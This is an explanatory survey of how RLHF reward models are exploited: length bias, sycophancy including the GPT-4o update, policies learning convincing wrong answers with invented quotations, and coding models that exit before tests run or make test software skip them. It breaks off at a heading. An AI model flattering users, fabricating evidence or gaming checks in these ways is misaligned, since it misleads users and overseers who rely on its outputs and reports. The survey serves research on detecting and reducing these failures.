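A reward model can give poor answers high scores even when labelers choose well, because it may learn a feature that merely tended to accompany the better answers. More labels of the same kind can correct this error, but they reinforce errors that come from the labelers' own mistakes. In real text, the two kinds of error usually occur together.

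### Longer responses

Language models tend to write longer answers after PPO training. Researchers had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO until Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain it explained. They used PPO to train policies based on Llama-7B on three preference datasets: human judgements of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). They then sorted responses into 20-token length bins and compared scores before and after PPO within each bin. The average gain within bins is the part of the improvement that length does not explain.

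| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before → after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| How often the preferred response in the data is the longer one | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between reward-model score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
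| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain from PPO came from longer responses, and only about 2% came from other changes. The 2% is a rough estimate because few responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept lengths closer together, the share from other changes was 15%. The Stack model had less to gain from length because it already wrote close to the length limit.

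For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that only measured how close a response came to a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained on human or simulated preferences. The judges were language models standing in for human annotators, and they may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting WebGPT model gave longer text than the length-only policy wrote (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its responses with more descriptive text.

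RLHF can turn labelers' weak preference for longer responses into a strong one in the policy. On WebGPT, people chose the longer response only 56% of the time, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Suppose that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns only which response is longer. The score difference that best fits these data is $\log(0.557/0.443)\approx0.23$, a small advantage that every longer response receives. At the KL coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a longer response by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or about 300, which makes a longer response nearly certain.

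The actual reward models came close to this. They gave the two responses in most training pairs nearly the same score. When they strongly favored one response, it was usually the longer one, and this was also true of most of the pairs they confidently got wrong. They seem to have learned to favor length from a small set of easy examples and to have learned little from the rest.

If the imbalance in the data were the only cause, removing it should help. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and won 57% of comparisons against the ordinary PPO policy. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was only 53% accurate, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Changes to PPO itself, such as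 a length penalty or a stronger KL penalty, usually shortened the responses but also lowered their reward, and the responses were still longer than the starting model's.

More recent reward models still overvalue presentation. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the headers, bold type and list markers from 18,537 responses without changing the wording. Scores from their 1.7-billion-parameter reward model fell by 0.49 standard deviations, while scores from the two stronger reward models they used as the gold standard fell by only 0.22. When they continued training with three reward models built from more preference data, the gold reward rose, but so did formatting and length. Some extra length may therefore be worth having, unless the gold models share the bias.

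### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to seek a person's approval in ways nobody wanted, for example by agreeing with a mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) includes a case in which GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions in this test.

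To test whether human judgements encourage models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on these features predicted the human choice 71% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the human judges also tended to prefer truthful responses.

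In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared people and a reward model on the same kind of choice. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. In 95% of cases, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher in 45% of cases. Crowd-workers who could not look anything up also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they chose the agreeing response, it was because they could not tell which argument was right. Flattery can't explain these choices, since the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

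When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same reward model selected less sycophantic responses. The model therefore contained information about truth that its ordinary score didn't fully use. The problem came partly from the reward model and partly from the people whose preferences it was trained on.

Optimizing against a reward model sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. Picking the best of up to 32 responses with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated their errors more often. But it was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

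*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 open checkpoints from five model families to find where sycophancy originates. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained model. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference optimization, so this difference does not by itself implicate the reward model.

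The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

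A weighted sum of rewards can favour flattery in this way even if the main signal is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a candid one and user ratings score it 2 points above. The flattering reply gets the higher total once the ratings make up more than a third of the weight. According to OpenAI, each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own. Its offline tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. None of its launch checks tested for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' approval, which was close to what training had just optimized.

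Neither account names the reinforcement learning algorithm, gives the signals' weights or reports the measured effect of any single change. The episode is evidence about the choice of rewards, but it can't show whether PPO made the problem better or worse than another algorithm would have.

### Wrong answers that convince

Training might also make errors harder to see for the people who are supposed to catch what the reward model misses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested this by running PPO on two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, they tried two learned reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs,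 they had too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest unit tests, to imitate the quick checks that people make.

They then hired 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, while the students had 10 minutes and could run the code.

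| Reward during PPO | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest unit tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. After training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more believable. In one case it supported a wrong claim about publishers' income with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the reader cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote but failed much of the full test suite. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness rose and wrong outputs were much less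 convincing than under the imperfect rewards.

The question-answering results have a serious weakness. The appendix's list of reward model inputs does not include the passage, so the reward models had no way to check a quotation. Other researchers reran the experiment from the published code and found that the code also cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to about 480 for the policy. In most cases the policy could not have known the answer. The models they trained picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could teach the policy little except how to sound right.

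These researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy with a longer context window and had it reason before answering. Reward rose again, and this time accuracy rose too, to about 70%. When they cut the same text from the story as in the original setup, accuracy was far lower, but it did not fall during training as it had in their rerun of that setup. The newer policy or the reasoning step must therefore account for part of the difference. They repeated only the Chatbot Arena version, not the human study.

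The original team replied that many training frameworks truncate text and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. They said they withheld the passage on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long documents either. They still call the result unintended deception, but accept that intention is a matter of degree. Their defence of withholding the passage is only partly convincing, because the readers in their study had it. The experiment shows that PPO can produce persuasive errors when the reward ignores the evidence, but its figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF does so.

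The programming result is better supported. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but even the critics doubted that this explained most of the effect. The programs still passed tests that the students wrote after training. However, this is evidence about PPO with a weak automatic checker, because the experiment used no learned reward model.

### Forecasting the effect of a repair

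A developer who finds one of these biases can edit the reward model, for instance by adding a penalty or retraining it on better data. Normally, the developer has to run training again to learn whether the edit worked. Wang and colleagues forecast the result from the current policy's responses and the scores that the original and edited reward models give those responses.

To first order, a small reinforcement learning step changes the average of any feature $f$, such as the number of headers, in proportion to its covariance with the reward among responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the change under the old reward model from the change under the new one gives the forecast:

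$$\Delta \bar f \;\approx\; \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\mathrm{new}}-r_{\mathrm{old}})\big]$$

Early in training, $\kappa$ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, it would be $1/\beta$. The calculation can be done without listing the features that the repair was meant to change.

Suppose that the policy gives four responses to a prompt, and the repaired model takes one point off those with headers.

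| Headers | Length in tokens | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 300 | −1 |
| 4 | 400 | −1 |

The covariance of the score change is −1 with headers and −50 with length. Dividing by their standard deviations, 2 and about 112, gives −0.50 and −0.45. Measured in standard deviations, responses should therefore get shorter almost as fast as they lose headers, even though the repair did not target length.

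To test the method, Wang and colleagues retrained their reward model in eight versions that raised or lowered the reward for headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version, the placebo, left all rewards unchanged. They fixed every forecast beforehand, then trained six starting policies against each version for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. The policies had 1.7 billion parameters. They used RLOO, which has no critic, like GRPO, and does not rescale rewards.

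In two of the eight versions, responses grew until 30 to 48% of them hit the length limit, and the analysis plan excluded such runs from the main comparison. For the other six, the covariance forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its predictions agreed across the starting policies. It explained 82% of the measured change in headers, list markers and length. The more obvious method, which is to delete a feature, measure how far the score drops, and predict from the new values of the features, explained 50% of the change overall and only 7% of the change in length. With one coefficient fixed in advance for each feature, the covariance forecast also explained 66% of the change when the team switched to the three reward models built from more data. In runs with GRPO, it explained 75% after an adjustment for GRPO's rescaling of rewards.

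Forecasting whether a repair would help was harder. Wang and colleagues applied the same formula to the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward. Between steps 20 and 30, the formula's ranking of the six edits nearly matched the observed ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. A 30-step trial run would have misled a developer just as badly, because the observed ranking had reversed by then. The ranking of the three better-trained reward models did not reverse.

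The policy departed most from the forecast after edits that lowered the reward for headers. It first moved as forecast, then went two to three times as far as forecast. In a later test with equal increases and cuts, policies again moved further after a cut, but the gold reward did not fall as they moved further, so it is still unclear why the rankings reverse.

The deletion experiment shows why fixing one bias at a time is risky. Removing only headers and bold type lowered the reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and removing only list markers lowered it by 0.03, but removing both lowered it by 0.49. List markers therefore add about 0.31 to the score without headers and bold type, eleven times as much as with them. Some of this increase may have arisen because the joint deletion also merged list items into paragraphs. Even so, penalizing headers alone could greatly increase the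 policy's reward for writing lists. It could also penalize something useful, since removing only headers and bold type lowered the gold score by 0.31, more than it lowered the reward model's score.

Wang and colleagues recommend recomputing the covariance at a checkpoint during training, because the incentive changes as the policy does. In one set of runs, 400 steps after a cut, the covariance had doubled at a KL coefficient of 0.02 and changed sign at 0.005. They did not test PPO. PPO's updates also favour responses with higher rewards, so the early forecast should roughly hold, but a critic's errors and a different pace of training could change how accurate it is and when it fails.

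## Does a better reward model, or none, solve the problem?

Correcting a reward model's weaknesses one at a time is slow, and fixing one can lead the policy to exploit another. Researchers have therefore looked for more general remedies. Some make the reward model more accurate, more conservative or more up to date, while others do without it. PPO needs scores that rank responses correctly, stay correct as the policy changes, and differ enough between responses for the policy to learn from them. A remedy can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

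### Accuracy and the gaps between scores

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks as people did. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy predicts which trained models real users prefer. They used nine popular reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer. Accuracy on an earlier set of human votes was the best predictor of the copies' ranking. The correlation reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by the kinds of prompt it handled worst, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. The reward model's size was a poor guide, as the copy trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model came last. Four of the nine copies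 scored slightly below the model they had started from, though within the margin of error.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), however, found that language models performed best when trained with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them.

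Suppose a policy gives responses A to D with 25% probability each and almost never produces E, which is gibberish. Two hypothetical reward models score the five responses as follows.

| Response | True quality | Compressed scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| E | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| *Pairs ranked correctly* | | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
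| *Average quality at the optimum, β = 0.1* | | 0.49 | 0.89 |

The compressed model makes no ranking errors, but it uses nearly all of its range to mark down gibberish that the policy doesn't write. To first order, a small training step changes average quality $q$ in proportion to its covariance with the score $r$, the same relation that Wang and colleagues used in their forecasts. The covariance is a product of three factors:

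$$\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)=\rho\,\sigma_q\,\sigma_r$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between quality and score, and $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_r$ are their standard deviations over the policy's own responses. The compressed model has a correlation of 1.00 but a $\sigma_r$ of only 0.011. The spread-out model, which swaps B and C, has a correlation of 0.79 and a $\sigma_r$ of 0.34, so quality initially improves 24 times as fast. Training longer doesn't help much if there is a KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the compressed scores can raise average quality from 0.45 to only 0.49, because gaps this small can't outweigh the penalty for moving further from the reference model.

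Razin and colleagues call $\sigma_r^2$ the reward variance. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to $(\sigma_r^2)^{-1/3}$, so it becomes ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller. When the variance is low, the gradient is small both at the starting policy and at nearby policies, so it can't grow quickly after the first few steps. In an idealized case where each response has its own adjustable parameter, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but scores one excellent response far above the rest.

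The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Common optimizers partly compensate for small gradients, and GRPO divides rewards by the spread within each group, so experiments are needed to measure the effect in practice. Razin and colleagues used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against five learned reward models, the gold reward, and an artificial reward model that kept the gold ranking but moved the scores closer together. The learned models ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs from the initial policy correctly, yet training with them raised the gold reward much faster than training with the artificial one. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, and Razin and colleagues note that other sets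 of reward models can give a different result. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

Early on, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, however, the gold reward under learned models levelled off sooner and could fall. High reward variance also doesn't help when the scores are wrong. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised the score it gave the most, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise to match.

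Frick's result is compatible with this because that team trained its models with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses. For each prompt, the preferred response was the one the reward model scored highest out of 16, and the rejected response came from a randomly chosen rank. Only the ranking affected the data, so compressed and spread-out scores in the same order would have produced identical training sets. Best-of-n also uses only the order, unlike PPO, which uses the scores themselves. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

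*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference between methods. In most of the benchmark's categories, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. Malik and colleagues then ran PPO with 17 reward models on an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores led to worse policies, but all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were built on different starting models, even if the reward model was near the top of the benchmark. Results also got worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model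 instead of downloading the finished reward model. They reported the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline, so their results are of little use for studying overoptimization.

That decline can reveal differences between reward models that otherwise look alike. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed about equally well in best-of-n, but under PPO two of them soon led to worse answers because the policy exploited their errors.

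### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that some mistakes have almost no effect and others speed up learning. A response that scores below the policy's average gets a negative advantage, so it hardly matters whether its score is a little too low or far too low. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never generates also has little effect at first, though the effect can grow if training goes on long enough.

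The helpful errors concern mediocre responses. Let a policy write an excellent response (reward 1) 1% of the time and a mediocre one (reward 0.8) 20% of the time, with the other 79% spread thinly over many bad ones (reward −1). The average reward is −0.62. In the simplest model, the parameter that controls a response's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the advantage:

$$0.01\times 1.62\approx 0.016 \;\;\text{(excellent)},\qquad 0.20\times 1.42\approx 0.28\;\;\text{(mediocre)}$$

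The mediocre response gains probability so much faster that the excellent one initially becomes rarer. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can then get stuck near the mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, its advantage is slightly negative and the excellent response can grow more likely from the start. The same mechanism makes some moderate errors harmful, because a bad but common response with a middling score can delay training even if that score is too low for the policy to settle on it permanently.

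Shang and colleagues used this to design a new accuracy measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with RLOO against each of 13 reward models. Their measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Comparisons on a fixed set of pairs, even adjusted in this way, still predict training results only weakly.

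### Scoring with caution

If several reward models disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong. An ensemble uses this disagreement to avoid rewarding doubtful responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization). The invented scores below show how each rule treats a padded answer that either one or all of five reward models score too highly.

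| | Plain answer | Padded answer, one model fooled | Padded answer, all fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 1.5 each | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 6 each |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Lowest score | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.5 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

When one model is badly wrong, the padded answer still gets the higher mean score, but both cautious rules rank the plain answer higher. When all five models make the same mistake, no rule can detect it because the models don't disagree.

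The same limit appears in the variance of the ensemble's error. Let each model's score be the true quality plus an error common to all $k$ models, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and an independent error of its own, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The mean score then has error variance

$$\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

Adding reward models to an ensemble reduces only the errors that differ between them. The errors they share come from what they have in common, such as the preference data, the labelers' habits and the language model they started from. Training pushes the policy towards responses that all the models overrate, because those still score highly.

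Coste and colleagues followed Gao's gold-reward method with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In one set of experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, the cautious rules for combining scores showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, but averaging the scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to stop it, which considerably lowered the final gold reward. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point while the scores remained useful.

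Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles gave less complete protection on human preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But two with different pretraining seeds gave their highest score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, and they disagreed more as PPO changed the policy. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models.

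Even so, policies exploited errors that every ensemble member shared. Summarization models wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual consistency and too long when trained for quality, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Unlike Coste's team, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked less well than the other rules for combining scores. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, so two reward models can agree about every comparison while one scores everything higher than the other. This makes the lowest score meaningless, so the team added a term to the loss to keep scores centred near zero.

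The labels probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. In Coste's experiments, another network supplied the preferences and the added noise was random, so the labels contained no systematic human mistakes. Pretraining several models makes an ensemble more diverse, but it takes a lot of compute and doesn't correct errors in the labels.

Later methods treat uncertainty more flexibly. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, by Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), balances average reward against the worst case over an ensemble, since optimizing only for the worst case can discard real improvements. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), policies that started from uniform probabilities and ignored the variance of the reward ended up worse than they began 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for policies that took it into account. This benefit depends on the variance estimates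 being informative, and they can't reveal a mistake that all the reward models make.

### Fresh labels as the policy changes

New human comparisons can expose a reward model's mistake if the labelers can recognize it. For example, once a policy starts producing many padded answers, people can compare them with plain ones, and a reward model trained on these comparisons should stop overrating the padding.

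The origin of the comparisons matters, as Razin and colleagues found with five learned reward models. All five were trained on gold labels, but the share of prompts with response pairs written by the initial policy varied from 0 to 100%, with the rest taken from a standard dataset. The model trained only on the policy's pairs ranked 66% of such pairs correctly and 63% of the standard ones. The model trained only on the standard dataset ranked 59% and 76% correctly. Anyone who used the standard pairs as a benchmark would have picked the second model, which had half the reward variance of the first and was less effective for training the policy.

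In iterated RLHF, developers repeat the cycle of sampling, labeling, reward-model training and policy training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the choices this involves in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using simulated preferences instead of human labelers. Overoptimization tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold preferences, but each round improved the policy less than the one before. This fits the earlier calculation from Gao's fitted curves.

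Results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy was reliable because the new reward model was guiding a policy that had not learned to exploit the old one, but it discarded earlier progress and limited how far optimization could go. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if that round had already overoptimized, so new labels are more useful before quality collapses than after.

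The simulated labelers were consistent and had unlimited attention, but human labelers who overlook a false quotation in the first round will probably overlook it in the third.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

A reasoning reward model writes out an assessment before giving a score, which should make it less dependent on surface features such as length or confident wording. It might solve a maths problem itself, list what a good answer needs, or check each claim in the response. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes one such system, RM-R1, which generates criteria and then evaluates candidate responses against them.

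The benefit varies with the task. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, chose the correct maths answer 89.8% of the time. The top-ranked reward model, which had only 8 billion parameters and gave scores directly, did so 77.6% of the time. On questions about whether an answer stayed on topic, the small model scored 98.4% and Gemini 80.5%, and the small model also had the higher overall average.

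Another difficulty in training is that judges that write their verdicts in words typically give coarse grades, such as 8 out of 10. If all of the policy's responses earn an 8, the reward variance is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from, however good the judge's reasoning was. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) introduces LatentRM, which writes an assessment and then outputs an ordinary numerical score. Training favours assessments that make the final score predict human choices better. Earlier hybrids learned to write assessments and to give scores as parallel tasks, so nothing ensured that the assessment improved the score.

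LatentRM reportedly outperformed direct, verbal and hybrid reward models both at predicting preferences and as a reward for RLHF, on tasks from open conversation to complex reasoning. The RLHF result is stronger evidence than a benchmark score alone, since the policy had a chance to exploit the reward model, but it doesn't rule out overoptimization under longer training. LatentRM still learns from preference data, so its assessments can justify whatever the labelers tended to choose. Writing an argument for every response also adds compute to each PPO update.

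### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy π* and solves it for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. The unknown constant cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy π under training in place of π*, gives a loss for the policy itself:

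$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without a critic or new samples. The policy serves as its own reward model, so errors from limited or biased comparisons remain.

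Because the loss depends only on two responses' probabilities, it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose each starts at 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.05%. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. Nearly 15% of the total probability has moved to other responses, which nobody has compared. PPO would at least sample some of these responses and score them.

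In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality also rises and then falls with DPO and two related methods. The decline often began before the end of the first pass through the data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that a policy used as a reward model tends to generalize worse than a reward model with a dedicated scoring layer, because it relies more on the particular words of a response.

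Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned PPO. They normalized the advantages, used large batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to competitive programming. They also showed that DPO can favour responses outside its data, as in the example above.

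Malik and colleagues' more recent results suggest a smaller gap. Their starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and DPO raised the average to 60.3 using the same preference data as their reward models. The best PPO run did better, but most runs with a decent reward model only matched DPO, and those with a mismatched one did much worse. They also picked the best PPO checkpoint after trying various settings, which favours PPO. A developer who can't run such a search may reasonably prefer DPO, though it doesn't protect against bad preference data.

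### Rewards from a program

Verifiable rewards also remove human preferences, so a response gets no extra reward for being long or flattering. But passing the check is still not the same as doing the task well. Shang and colleagues point out that maths checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread an answer's format, while unit tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail.

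Policies do exploit these gaps. In Wen's experiment, the policy learned to write programs that passed two simple tests but were no more correct than before. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe more blatant cases in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. While OpenAI was training a reasoning model on coding tasks, the model learned to end a program before the tests ran, or to raise an error that made the testing software skip them. Either trick earned the reward without solving the task. Developers can fix a checker more easily than a learned reward model because the flaw is in readable code, but they have to find the flaw first.

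Giving partial credit can hinder learning even when the checker makes no errors. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on prompts that each carried two checkable constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the initial policy, partial credit could leave the policy in the mediocre-response trap, satisfying only the easier constraint, while the stricter reward let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. However, a policy that never meets both constraints gets no signal from the strict reward, and in some of the experiments partial credit succeeded where the strict reward failed.

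Reward variance also matters in GRPO, because all the advantages are zero if every response in a group is right or every one is wrong. *ReDit* (2025) proposes adding random noise to such discrete rewards and reports faster learning. But noise unrelated to the response carries no information about which response was better. If the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO would even scale the noise up to full-sized advantages. Any benefit must therefore come from something other than better distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

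Another way to get more signal is to add a learned reward to the checker's correctness reward. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) tested this with PPO on maths problems, using some reward models that scored whole solutions and others that scored each reasoning step. These models were good at selecting among finished solutions, but adding them to training often brought no improvement over the correctness reward alone and sometimes made the result worse. Policies learned to collect reward by repeating steps that were correct but unnecessary.

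Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 point and each sound-looking step earns 0.9. A correct solution with 5 steps then earns 5.5 points and one with 30 steps earns 28, so padding can add far more than the answer does. The paper proposes two repairs that put an upper limit on the total. Clipping caps each step's reward at zero, so good steps add nothing and bad ones still lower the total. Delta rewards each step with the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, and most of these terms cancel in the sum. With these limits, the learned rewards could help without rewarding length.

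Most requests to an assistant have no reference answer to check against, and even when there is one, correctness only partly captures what users prefer. In Frick and colleagues' study, a reward model's accuracy on human votes predicted users' choices better than its accuracy at recognizing correct answers. When the goal is to satisfy users' preferences, an automatic checker can supply part of the reward, but the rest still has to come from human judgement or a model that imitates it.

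## Why does PPO lose the training signal in long responses?

As responses grow, even a correct reward has more trouble reaching the tokens that earned it, because generalized advantage estimation (GAE) gives the reward less weight at tokens further from it. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with PPO. Its accuracy on competition maths fell from the start, and its responses became much shorter.

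The ByteDance team blamed two common practices. One is setting GAE's λ to 0.95, a default from simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is noisy. The other is starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which seems natural because both networks read text and output a number.

### How the reward fades

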